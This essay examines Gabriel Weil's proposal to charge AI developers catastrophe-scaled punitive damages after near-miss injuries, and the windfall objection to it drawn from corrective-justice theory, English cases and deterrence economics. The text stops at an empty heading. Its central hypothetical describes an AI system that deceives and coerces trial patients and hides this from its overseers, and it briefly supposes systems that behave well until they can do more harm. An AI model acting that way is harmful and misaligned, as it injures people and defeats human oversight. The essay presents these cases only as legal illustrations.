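# The windfall objection to awarding one plaintiff damages for AI risks imposed on everyone

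## How a small AI injury could lead to a catastrophe-sized award

The windfall objection criticizes a proposal for making AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under his proposal, a person injured by an AI system could collect far more than the cost of her injury, because the award would also reflect a much larger disaster that the system risked but did not cause. The objection concerns who gets the extra money.

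The proposal belongs to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, such as car accidents, medical malpractice, defective products and physical attacks. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever she holds responsible (the defendant) for money, called damages. Usually she gets compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for her loss. In episode 28 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk, Weil described the ideal sum as one that would leave her indifferent between the injury with the payment and no injury. Sometimes a court also awards her punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are meant to punish or deter the defendant.

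Most of these suits are for negligence, so the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A few activities fall under a harsher rule, strict liability. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the harm that results, however careful he was. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI the same way. The windfall would come from punitive damages, since under strict liability alone the plaintiff would still recover only her own loss.

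Having to pay compensation also encourages people to avoid injuring others in the first place. A driver who expects to pay for anyone he hits has a reason to put his phone away, and Weil wants AI developers to have the same kind of reason to be careful. They sell to customers while putting other people at risk, and the price of the product doesn't reflect that risk (economists call this a negative externality). Compensatory damages can make the company bear the cost of ordinary injuries, but not of the largest ones.

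### Why nobody can collect after a catastrophe

If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to file a lawsuit. A lesser disaster might leave survivors but no working courts. Even in a much smaller disaster, the damages can exceed what the developer is able to pay. Weil's usual example is an AI system that kills a million people. US regulatory agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which puts the loss at $10 trillion. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to top out around $10 billion, enough to cover a thousand deaths at that value. The developer would go bankrupt, and most of the victims' claims would go unpaid.

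An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it. Nobody knows exactly how large that is. Weil used $1 trillion in his draft, a hundred times the figure he gave for existing policies, and suggested that courts start from a low threshold and let a developer prove that it can buy more coverage. People who study insurance now take losses in this range seriously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the possible damage from AI-enabled catastrophes in the hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and finds that the worst losses from a single incident appear to be rising even as incidents become rarer relative to use.

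When a developer's assets can't cover the harm it causes, victims go unpaid, and the developer also has less incentive to avoid the harm beforehand. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example. A developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion and earns more profit. Society's expected loss is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. If the developer has $500 billion, its own expected loss under strict liability is $5 billion either way, because it can't lose more than it has, so it picks the more dangerous release for the extra profit.

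Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, takes this as a reason to keep negligence as the main rule, because a developer that might escape liability by being careful still has a reason to take care, even when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Weil would instead collect the money earlier if it can't be collected afterwards.

Weil's position conflicts with proposals that impose liability only after a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable once their model has caused catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. For harms near the bottom of that range, the bill could work much like ordinary liability, since insurers can cover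 a billion-dollar loss, but damages for the largest harms would bankrupt a developer before it had paid them in full. The bill also spreads liability across several companies. In a discussion of his summary post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimated that joint liability raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

### Charging for the near-miss

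Weil's answer depends on near-misses, incidents that did limited harm but could have become catastrophes. A near-miss leaves an injured person who can sue and a developer that can still pay. Weil proposes a catastrophe-scaled award in these cases, meaning punitive damages set by the expected harm of an uninsurable catastrophe that was risked but did not happen.

In his main example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of reporting the problem to its human overseers, it deceives some patients and coerces others into taking part, and hides what it is doing. The drug makes the participants badly ill, and they sue.

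The case involves a few sick patients, but it is a near-miss because it shows that the system would deceive people to pursue a goal in a way its operators never intended. Perhaps it got caught because its goals were narrow or its time horizon was short. A system with broader goals and a longer time horizon might have behaved well until it could do much more damage. Weil argues that the people who deployed the system couldn't have known in advance which kind they had. They presumably thought it was safe, or they wouldn't have deployed it.

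*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a numerical example of the case. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. If that amount is awarded as punitive damages and split evenly, each participant receives $20 million, two hundred times her loss, on top of her $100,000 in compensation.

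Weil pointed out on AXRP that criminal law does something similar, punishing attempted murder with a longer sentence than a beating that causes the same injury. But his reason for the extra damages is deterrence. A developer that expects to pay for the catastrophic risks it takes, whether or not they materialize, has a reason to reduce them, or to hold back a system until it knows how. In principle, the threat of damages could be enough, and no developer would ever have to pay them.

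All this assumes that near-misses happen and that they are related to the catastrophes. Weil concedes both points. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he calculates that if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable value. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, they can't do much about the most extreme risks. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that smaller harms correlated with the catastrophic ones might be hard to find, and that punitive damages would send developers a noisy and indirect signal about what to fix. It prefers a government insurance scheme with premiums priced to the risk. Still, some link between smaller and larger disasters is a common working assumption in this literature. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats existential risks as plainly beyond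 the commercial market, but expects work on lesser catastrophes to reduce existential risks to the extent that the two are correlated.

### The formula

The even split in the clinical-trial example works because every participant suffered the same loss in the same way. For the general case, Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that any one plaintiff should receive:

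S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The plaintiff's punitive damages | $800 million |
| N | Total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that no one could collect for if it happened | $80 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's compensatory damages | $1 million |
| CT | Total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that can be compensated in practice | $100 million |
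| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | Equal to EA |
| EA | Average elasticity of the uninsurable risk across all the compensable harms | Equal to EP |

N, the sum to be divided, is an expected value, the probability of each uninsurable outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. Weil sets it at what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of the wrongful act, here the decision to train or deploy the system, with the information the developer had or should have had. Evaluators may use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine more closely, but they shouldn't raise their probabilities because of it, since nobody knew about it when the developer made its decision.

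Weil suggests estimating N by testing the system on specific routes to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the probability that the system can follow a given route, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm across the routes gives a lower bound, because testers may not have thought of every route.

CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of the compensable harm. Someone who suffered 1% of it gets 1% of N, before any adjustment.

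The elasticities make the adjustment. EP measures how far the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have protected everyone else from the catastrophe. EP is 1 if measures that halve her expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. Dividing EP by the average elasticity, EA, gives a larger share of the money to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely tied to the catastrophic risk and a smaller share to the others.

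Without this term, every injury would carry a surcharge proportional to its size, whatever its cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. Fixing that fault would presumably do very little to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a misled passenger's claim should have an EP near zero and bring almost nothing in punitive damages. The deceived patients' case is different because protecting them would require the developer to address the system's tendency to deceive.

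Weil also considers that a developer might suppress the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the large risk in place. Under the formula, cutting CT while N stays the same would lower the developer's compensatory damages but not its total punitive damages, because the same N would be divided among fewer injuries. Weil acknowledges that the formula has a gap, since a developer that eliminated compensable injuries altogether would owe no punitive damages.

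### The worked case

Suppose a developer deploys a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. N is one millionth of that, or $80 billion.

The system does nothing of the kind. It does, however, cause $100 million of ordinary, compensable harm, as the clinical-trial system did, and one of the people it injures has lost $1 million. Assume that her injury is neither more nor less closely connected to the catastrophic risk than anyone else's, so that EP/EA = 1. Then:

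S = $80 billion × ($1 million / $100 million) × 1 = $800 million

She receives $1 million in compensatory damages and $800 million in punitive damages. If the other injured people, who suffered the remaining $99 million of harm, also sue, the punitive awards add up to $80 billion. Weil is aiming for that total because the developer then pays the expected cost of the risk it took.

The figures are illustrative, and the award is extremely sensitive to them. The same plaintiff would get $80 million if the probability were one in ten million and $80 billion if it were one in 10,000. Under Weil's own example, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss, she would get $20 million. Experts disagree about these probabilities by far more than a factor of ten, and a jury would have to choose among them. Weil isn't especially worried about this, and told AXRP that juries only need to be roughly right on average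 because the developer responds to what it expects to pay. This is less comfortable for plaintiffs, since two people with identical injuries could receive very different sums.

The value placed on the catastrophe is also open to dispute. The worked case counts only people now alive, but Weil speaks of "killing eight billion people and all future civilization", and counting future generations would raise N, perhaps enormously. Existing tort law would greatly reduce the value. When someone dies, her estate can sue for what she suffered before death and certain relatives can sue for what they lost, but in almost every state no one can sue for the value of her life to her. Weil notes that this rule, taken literally, has the absurd result that a quick and painless extinction would generate no damages. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, and he would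 like legislatures to change the rule. The $10 million figure comes from regulators, and awards in tort cases tend to be lower.

CT is also ambiguous in a way that can change the award a good deal. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also writes that estimating it means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. In the worked case, both are $100 million. Now suppose that, at deployment, those injuries had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. The expected compensable harm was then $10 million. If CT means actual harm, the developer pays $80 billion one time in ten, so on average it pays for only a tenth of the risk it created. If CT means expected harm, the developer pays for the full risk on average, but the plaintiff's share rises to a tenth of N and her award to $8 billion. Full deterrence therefore requires larger awards when near-misses are rarer.

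Somebody also has to be able to pay the award. A total of $80 billion is eight times Weil's $10 billion estimate of the ceiling on existing insurance policies, though well under the $1 trillion he used in his draft. A very rich developer might be able to pay that much, but a near-miss judgment against a smaller one could itself be too large to collect.

### What current law allows

No American court could award the $800 million today simply because the system was dangerous. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Ramakrishnan quotes the usual formulation from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, under which the defendant's conduct must be outrageous because of an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ordinary carelessness doesn't meet that standard, and neither does conduct that creates only strict liability,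 which requires no carelessness at all. A developer that tested its clinical-trial system conscientiously and sincerely believed it to be safe would owe the patients only compensation.

Some developers might meet the standard anyway. Ramakrishnan argues that a company would "invite a punitive damages award" if it released a dangerous model and then defended itself by saying it had no way to reduce the danger. On that view, the threshold is less of a barrier than Weil supposes, at least for a company that knew its model was dangerous.

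Even a reckless developer, though, would owe only the familiar kind of punitive damages, which does not include awards scaled to a catastrophe. Weil himself says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on counterfactual injuries or unrealized risks. The nearest established use involves a defendant who has already hurt many people, most of whom will never sue, perhaps because each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer or because they don't know who caused it. The extra damages then stand in for injuries that occurred, whereas in the worked case the other 8 billion people are unharmed.

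Weil thinks that state courts have the power to make both changes, dropping the malice-or-recklessness requirement and allowing awards for unrealized risk. He doesn't expect them to. Courts have long ignored similar advice from better-known scholars, he told AXRP, and he sees no way for them to drop the requirement for AI alone, so the change would spread through the whole of tort law. He puts more hope in legislation, which could also announce the rule before the first injury. (Either route would have to get past the limits that the US Constitution places on punitive damages.)

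He still argues for this approach. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk where he would present punitive damages for uninsurable risks alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance. Ramakrishnan's article lists the 2024 draft as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, under the new title "Closing the AI Accountability Gap". The 2024 version discussed legislation to divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which hinted that the plaintiff might not be the right person to receive all of the money.

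In the worked case, the plaintiff collects $1 million for her own injury and $800 million for a danger the developer imposed on everyone alive. The windfall objection is that damages are meant to repair the wrong done to the person who sues, and that she has no better claim to the $800 million than anyone else whose life the developer put at risk.

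## The corrective-justice objection

Most arguments for making a wrongdoer pay extra are about the wrongdoer: he deserves it, he shouldn't keep what he gained, or other people need a reason not to copy him. In *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* (2000), Ernest Weinrib, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, pointed out that such arguments give a court grounds for taking the money from the defendant but none for giving it to the plaintiff. He was discussing lawsuits in which the plaintiff asks for the defendant's profits instead of her own losses, but the same problem arises in the worked case. Even if everyone agrees that the developer should pay $800 million for the danger it created, the plaintiff still needs a reason why the money should go to her and not to a hospital, the Treasury or a stranger on another continent who ran the same risk of dying.

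### Weinrib on rights and duties

Weinrib's theory of corrective justice belongs to a tradition that runs from Aristotle through Kant and Hegel. Corrective justice is the principle that a wrongdoer must repair the wrong done to the person wronged. Weinrib starts from the fact that a private lawsuit joins one particular plaintiff to one particular defendant. He asks why the plaintiff recovers from this defendant and not from someone more evil, and why the defendant pays this plaintiff when other people need the money more. He answers that they are the doer and the sufferer of a single injustice. The plaintiff's right not to suffer the injury is the basis of the defendant's duty not to inflict it, a relation Weinrib calls correlativity.

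Correlativity limits what can count as a reason in private law. Whatever shows that the defendant did an injustice must also show that the plaintiff suffered it, so a fact about only one of them, such as the defendant's wickedness or the plaintiff's poverty, can't justify an award. Correlativity also limits the sum, because damages exist to undo the injustice and so must equal that injustice expressed in money. A plaintiff who asks for more asks for something "literally beyond his or her entitlement".

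One of Weinrib's examples shows how exact he wants the match to be. A company used someone else's egg-washing machine without permission and saved the cost of washing eggs by hand. Weinrib thinks the company should have paid the machine's rental value, because owning a machine includes owning the value of its use. In his view, the company didn't owe what it saved on labor, even though it couldn't have made the saving without the wrong, because the machine's owner had no right that anybody wash eggs by hand.

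Weinrib thinks a deliberate wrong calls for a larger award only where the defendant's attitude affected the plaintiff in particular, though many people feel that deliberateness is enough. Damages can compensate the plaintiff for an insult, for example. If a thug is paid to beat someone up, the victim can claim the fee, because the thug treated the victim's body as something he could sell. Usually, though, a person who knowingly violates a right shows contempt for rights in general, and Weinrib leaves that to the criminal law. The defendant may deserve punishment, but damages awarded to punish him give the plaintiff a windfall.

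He rejects deterrence for the same reason. A court that sets damages to influence future defendants treats the plaintiff as "a convenient conduit of social consequences". *Punishment and Disgorgement as Contract Remedies* (Weinrib, 2003) illustrates this with an English case in which a former spy published his memoirs in breach of contract. The judges gave the profits to the British government, partly to preserve the trust of informants and the morale of the secret service. Weinrib replies that such goals are "indifferent to the question of who might get the profits", since giving the money to someone else would serve them equally well.

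### Coleman on wrongful losses

In *The Practice of Corrective Justice* (1995), Jules Coleman argues that corrective justice requires anyone responsible for another person's wrongful loss to repair it. He reaches this view by considering which misfortunes give which people a reason to act. A hurricane gives everyone in the community a reason to help the victims, although nobody caused it. If someone promises to meet a friend for lunch and doesn't show up, only that person has a reason to apologize. The duty to repair a wrongful loss resembles the duty to apologize because it falls on the person responsible, not the whole community.

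Coleman's earlier theory was about cancelling wrongful losses, and less about who cancelled them. According to the legal philosopher John Gardner, Coleman revised it by accepting his critics' idea that the wrongdoer in particular owes the repair, but he still held that the thing to repair is the loss, not the wrong itself. Weinrib, in *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, later counted Coleman's work as part of a growing agreement among tort theorists.

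In the worked case, the remaining difference makes Coleman's view the harsher of the two. The plaintiff lost $1 million, and the other 8 billion people lost nothing because the catastrophe never happened. If corrective justice requires only that losses be repaired, the $800 million repairs nothing, and paying it to everyone who was in danger would serve corrective justice no more than paying it to her.

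Weinrib's theory concerns rights as well as losses, so one could argue under it that the developer wronged people merely by putting them at risk. Whether it did is a hard question. Even if it did, the plaintiff could claim only for the risk to herself, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life valued at $10 million is worth $10.

### The objection in five steps

Neither philosopher was writing about AI. Applied to Weil's proposal, their shared argument comes out like this:

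1. A plaintiff can claim damages only to repair a wrong that the defendant did to her.
2. A sum of money repairs that wrong only to the extent that it reflects what the defendant did to her.
3. The developer wronged this plaintiff by causing her a $1 million injury.
4. The other $800 million reflects a danger to 8 billion people.
5. She therefore has no claim to the $800 million, even if the developer ought to pay it.

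A defender of Weil's formula might dispute step 4 because the plaintiff's injury does affect the calculation. She receives 1% of the $80 billion because she suffered 1% of the compensable harm. But that fraction only divides the money among the people who can sue. If the system had done $10 million of ordinary harm instead of $100 million, and her own injury had been the same, her share would have risen to 10% and her punitive damages to $8 billion, even though the developer had done nothing more to her. It is hard to see how a sum that grows tenfold when other people suffer less could measure the wrong to her.

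The elasticity term ties the award more closely to her case, because it depends on whether the precautions that would have protected her would also have prevented the catastrophe. This is a good reason to think her lawsuit will lead developers to take the right precautions, but it doesn't make the danger to other people a wrong against her.

Step 5 is narrower than it may look. In *Punishment and Private Law*, Wayne Courtney and James Goudkamp observe that the windfall objection isn't about punishing the defendant, since it would disappear if the state took the money or if the defendant suffered a setback that enriched nobody. So the objection leaves Weil's case for charging the developer $80 billion intact, but it rules out the usual way of collecting the money, an award to the plaintiff.

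### Three different complaints

People who call an award a windfall may have any of several grievances in mind, and the five steps support only one of them.

The supported complaint is that the plaintiff gets money the developer doesn't owe her. By Weil's own standard of ideal compensation, $1 million already leaves her no worse off for the injury. With $801 million, she would be delighted that the system had deceived her. Courtney and Goudkamp quote another corrective-justice theorist, Allan Beever, who holds that a plaintiff can't justly demand to end up better off than if no one had wronged her. The court could meet this complaint by sending the $800 million to any other recipient, or by destroying it.

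Burning the money would not answer the complaint that the other people at risk get nothing. These people are nonparties, meaning that the developer's conduct affects them but they aren't part of the lawsuit. If all the injured people sued and the whole $80 billion went to the 8 billion people in danger, each would get $10. But nonparties need their own argument for getting that money, and on Coleman's view corrective justice doesn't give them one, because they have no losses to repair.

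The last objection is that the plaintiff's award depends on luck. Everyone alive ran the same risk of extinction, but she collects because she also happened to enroll in a clinical trial that injured her. A patient with an identical $1 million injury from an ordinary badly run trial would get only $1 million. Courtney and Goudkamp accept that whether your injurer deserves punishment can be a matter of chance. This objection is weak on its own, because ordinary tort law also depends on luck. When one careless driver hits a pedestrian and another gets home safely, nobody minds that only the injured pedestrian can sue. Luck becomes troubling when the money isn't for the injury, and then the problem is that the developer doesn't owe it to her.

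Some of the extra money may not be a windfall. Courtney and Goudkamp point out that compensatory damages often don't fully compensate plaintiffs, particularly in the United States, where the winner usually pays her own lawyer. If the lawyer takes a third of what she recovers, the plaintiff in the worked case would need $1.5 million to keep $1 million. The first $500,000 of punitive damages would therefore only cover her lawyer's fee, and the remaining $799.5 million would still need to be justified.

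### The English cases

English judges approved awards like this long before anyone had a theory of them. In 1763 government officers raided the *North Briton*, a political paper, and held a journeyman printer named Huckle for about six hours. They treated him well and fed him beefsteaks and beer. The jury gave him £300, though the chief justice thought £20 might have been enough for the personal injury alone. The court upheld the award as an example to officials who abused their power.

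Two centuries later, in *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether to abolish punitive damages (English lawyers call them exemplary damages). Union men at the airline BOAC had threatened an unlawful strike to force out a colleague, Rookes, who lost his job and sued them. Lord Devlin thought that punitive damages mixed up the civil and criminal law, but that precedent and several statutes had made them impossible to remove, so he limited them instead. Apart from cases covered by statute, a court could award them only for oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional acts by government servants, or against defendants who had calculated that their wrong would earn them more than they would have to pay in compensation.

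Lord Devlin added that the plaintiff must be "the victim of the punishable behaviour". Otherwise a jury that wanted to punish oppressive conduct could give a windfall to someone the conduct had not affected, and the anomaly of exemplary damages would become "an absurdity". The plaintiff in the worked case passes this test because the developer's system hurt her. But another part of the speech is less helpful to her. Rookes's lawyer had argued that the strikers' flagrant breach of their contracts with BOAC should increase Rookes's damages. Lord Devlin answered that the breach had distressed Rookes no more than it distressed the airline's passengers, whose interests the strikers had also disregarded. He was discussing extra compensation for hurt feelings, not punishment, but the reasoning carries over easily, because the danger of extinction affected the plaintiff in the same way as everyone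 else.

Eight years later, in the House of Lords' *Cassell & Co Ltd v Broome (No 1)* (1972), Lord Reid called punitive damages "a pure and undeserved windfall at the expense of the defendant". David Irving had written a book blaming a retired naval captain, Broome, for the destruction of an Arctic convoy in the Second World War. Broome sued for libel, and the jury awarded him £15,000 in compensation and £25,000 in punitive damages. Lord Reid explained that a jury sets compensation by considering how much the plaintiff ought to receive, but sets punitive damages by considering how much the defendant ought to pay. This is very close to Weinrib's complaint that punishment concerns only one side of the wrong, and Weinrib cites English judges in support.

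Lord Wilberforce doubted that anyone could safely assume that the purpose of tort law is compensation, "still less that it ought to be". A man whose neighbor assaults him may sue to recover his losses, to teach the neighbor a lesson or to vindicate his rights, and may not know which he wants most. Lord Wilberforce conceded that the opponents of punitive damages might have a slightly more logical case, but he didn't think English law had ever been governed by logic.

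The two judges voted the opposite way from what their arguments would suggest. Lord Reid considered himself bound by long-established practice and voted with the majority to let Broome keep the £25,000. Lord Wilberforce would have set the verdict aside because he thought asking the jury for compensation and punishment separately had encouraged it to count the same bad conduct twice.

For a time the English courts restricted punitive damages further, to the kinds of claim for which courts had awarded them before 1964. The House of Lords dropped that restriction in *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* (2001), and Building Law Monthly's *Exemplary Damages* predicted a gradual expansion as a result. American courts never cut back punitive damages in this way, and many of their judges have got used to the windfall. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2003) quotes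 a California appeals court that called it "simply a side effect" of the way the common law punishes and deters. Sharkey also points out that the two standard justifications for punitive damages, retribution and deterrence, have no bearing on who receives them.

### Does the objection prove too much?

If the five steps are sound, they seem to rule out Captain Broome's £25,000 and most of the printer's £300 as well as the $800 million. Judgments like these have been ordinary for two and a half centuries, so a principle that implies they were wrong could easily be what needs revising.

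Weinrib mostly accepts the result. He tries to justify extra damages where a defendant broke the law for profit by treating them as a way of making the defendant give up the gain. In a footnote, he tentatively extends this to a company that skips a precaution because it has calculated that paying victims will cost less, and suggests that the company might owe what it saved. His example is Ford, which declined to recall cars with unsafe gas tanks because a recall would have cost $100 million more than it was worth. A jury awarded one victim $125 million in punitive damages, later cut to $3.5 million.

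This gives the plaintiff in the worked case something, provided that the developer knowingly traded her safety for money. If it saved $50 million by skipping tests, and the injured people divided that sum in proportion to their losses, she would get $500,000. The division is an assumption, and Weinrib admits that having many possible plaintiffs makes it hard to decide who should receive the gain. However the gain is divided, the size of the award would depend on what the tests cost, not on how many people the system might have killed.

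Courtney and Goudkamp don't think the rescue works even for the ordinary cases. Judges set punitive damages mainly by how badly the defendant behaved, not by what he gained, and the theory doesn't support an award to someone whom the police have abused. Their more basic criticism is that even if Weinrib is right that private law mostly concerns the relation between two parties, it doesn't follow that it should concern nothing else.

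Weinrib answers that a legal practice as old and sophisticated as the common law must aim at coherence, so anything that doesn't fit is a mistake by the law's own standards. But lawmakers can have several aims and tolerate some untidiness, as Lord Wilberforce thought English law had done. Step 1 is therefore much less secure as a rule for all damages than as a description of compensation.

A less strict rule would still support the objection to the $800 million. Someone can believe that a plaintiff may collect punitive damages for what the defendant did to her, but not for what he risked doing to everyone else. Lord Devlin held roughly this position, since he kept punitive damages but required the person collecting them to be the victim.

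### Punishment for the plaintiff's own mistreatment

Thomas Colby, a law professor at George Washington University, made the fullest historical case for this narrower position in *Beyond the Multiple Punishment Problem* (2003). On his account, punitive damages originally punished the private wrong to the individual victim, including the affront to her dignity, while the criminal law dealt with the wrong to the public. The victim could keep the money because the punishment was for what the defendant had done to her. Colby argued that American courts went astray when they let juries in one person's lawsuit punish a company for the whole of the harm it had done to society. That is a criminal penalty in all but name, and the defendant faces it without the protections of a criminal trial. (The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Philip Morris v. Williams* in 2007.)

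One argument fits punitive damages into corrective justice. Lee (2007), in *Contract Damages, Corrective Justice and Punishment*, borrows the philosopher Jean Hampton's idea that a wrongdoer can inflict a moral injury as well as a material one, by treating the victim as someone who counts for less. Punishment redresses that injury. If so, a punitive award can repair an injury the defendant did to the plaintiff, and step 2 allows it. Weinrib would reply that contempt for rights usually isn't aimed at anyone in particular. That reply seems weak when an official flogs a soldier out of spite, but it is stronger when an AI developer had never heard of the patients its system would deceive and was at fault for being indifferent to them, whoever they were.

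John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham reject the idea that tort law is fundamentally about repair. Under their civil recourse theory, a person who has been wronged gets a legal power to respond to the wrongdoer through the courts, because the state forbids her to take revenge herself. She decides whether to use it. The money she wins is redress for the wrong and need not equal her loss. In *A Theory of Punitive Damages* (2005), Zipursky argued that a plaintiff who was wronged willfully or maliciously is entitled to be punitive toward the defendant, which would explain why she can demand more than compensation and why she keeps the excess.

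This avoids step 1 without justifying the $800 million. Civil recourse belongs to the person wronged, and she can use it only for the wrong done to her. Zipursky recognized that states also use punitive damages to punish and regulate on the public's behalf, through the plaintiff. But he treated this as a separate function, which resembles a criminal fine and requires stricter safeguards. Nearly all of the $800 million would serve that function.

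None of these writers offers a formula, so any figure for the worked case is an estimate, but the English awards give a rough scale. Captain Broome's punitive damages were about 1.7 times his compensation, which would give the plaintiff $1.7 million. The printer's jury awarded about £280 on top of the £20 that might have compensated him, or fourteen times as much, which would give her $14 million. A jury might go higher if it decided that the developer had known its system could deceive people and released it anyway, because recklessness toward everyone is also evidence of recklessness toward her. But the award would still be for her mistreatment, so it wouldn't rise tenfold just because someone raised the estimated probability of extinction from one in a million to one in 100,000.

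If the developer had been careful and honestly believed the system was safe, Colby, Goldberg and Zipursky would award the plaintiff no punitive damages, since there would be nothing to punish. Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophic risk in that situation too. Even against a reckless developer, awarding every injured person fourteen times their compensation would total $1.4 billion, while Weil's formula requires $80 billion.

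## The deterrence view that the recipient does not matter

Economists who study tort law usually think of damages as a price. If a company has to pay for the harm it does, it will take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent and skip the ones that cost more. This works as long as the company pays the right amount. A developer facing an $801 million judgment has the same reason to be careful whether the money goes to the injured plaintiff or to a hospital, so a deterrence theorist can regard the plaintiff's windfall as a side effect.

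The standard statement of this view is *Punitive Damages* (1998), by A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm he caused. Without the extra damages, a company that expects to get away with some of its harm will take too little care. (They mention one other possible reason, which is to take away the illicit gains that people get from malicious acts.)

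### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

If a wrongdoer does harm H and has to pay for it only with probability p, total damages should be:

D = H / p

Suppose a company sells heaters that sometimes start fires, and each fire does $1 million of damage. Only one fire in four leaves enough evidence to trace it to the heater, so p = 1/4. Better parts would cost the company $600,000 per fire prevented. It should buy them, since each fire prevented avoids $1 million of damage. But if courts award only compensatory damages, preventing a fire saves the company an average of only $250,000, so it makes more money by not buying the parts.

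Dividing $1 million by 1/4 gives $4 million, of which $1 million is compensation and $3 million is punitive damages. The company now pays an average of $1 million per fire, so it buys the parts. If it didn't, over four fires it would do $4 million of harm and pay $4 million, all of it to one of the four homeowners.

Larger awards aren't always better. If the parts cost $1.5 million per fire prevented, society would be better off without them. Damages of $4 million would let the company leave them out, but damages of $10 million would push it to buy them anyway or to stop selling heaters that people want. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, warns that excessive damages lead customers to buy too little of the product. Calandrillo would therefore award punitive damages only where the wrongdoer might have escaped liability, but would not require outrageous conduct. The economists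 thus agree with Weil in opposing the current requirement of malice or recklessness.

Courts haven't taken much of this advice. According to Sharkey's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013), the US Supreme Court has "all but rejected" economic deterrence as a basis for punitive damages in favor of retribution, though state courts and legislatures keep some freedom to adopt deterrence.

The result also depends on whose p the court uses. Richard Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* points out that a company that behaves better usually has a lower chance of being punished. Suppose each fire does $1 million of harm, and a careful heater company pays for one fire in eight while the average company pays for one in four. A multiplier based on the careful company's own record would charge it $8 million each time it lost, which cancels the benefit of losing less often. A multiplier based on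 the average would charge it $4 million, so it would keep that benefit and have an extra reason to be careful.

In these calculations, the company compares the price of the parts with p × D, and D is the same whoever receives the money. Deterrence depends on the company's net cost, which can be lower than the judgment. For instance, American businesses can generally deduct punitive damages from their taxable income, so at the federal corporate rate of 21%, an $800 million award costs a profitable developer about $632 million.

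### Harm that never happened

Weil's proposal also aims to make a company's expected payments equal the expected harm it does. The heater company escapes paying when the evidence burns, but after an extinction nobody could sue. The probability of liability, p, would be zero, and Polinsky and Shavell's formula cannot be applied because it divides by p. Weil proposes charging for the near-miss instead.

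Taken literally, Polinsky and Shavell's condition would give the plaintiff in the worked case only compensation. The developer caused $100 million of harm, and if every injured person sues, it does not escape liability for any of it. A court can reach $80 billion only if it counts the harm the developer risked as well as the harm it caused.

An economist should be willing to take that step. The developer decides whether to deploy the system before anyone knows what will happen, and at that point the $80 billion is part of the expected cost of its decision. If the developer won't have to pay it in the disaster, charging for it on some other occasion can restore the incentive. Here too, it doesn't matter to economists whether the developer acted with malice or who receives the money.

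Their confidence in the numbers is harder to justify for AI risks. A court can learn from experience how often heater fires go untraced, and a small mistake has limited consequences. If p is really 1/5, the award should have been $5 million instead of $4 million. Courts have no comparable record of extinctions, so an estimate of the risk could easily be off by a factor of a hundred.

There is also a difference in how a company can reduce what it pays. The heater company saves money by having fewer fires, even if no judge understands what it did to the heaters. A developer that makes a catastrophe less likely saves money only if the change also prevents near-misses, or if the people estimating the risk notice it and lower their estimate. Otherwise, the developer might do better to spend its safety budget on whatever those people measure. So before he can borrow the economists' conclusion,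 Weil needs to show that courts can estimate catastrophic risk tolerably well and that the injuries they see are related to it. (The elasticity term in his formula is supposed to take care of the second point.)

### Why the recipient can matter to an economist

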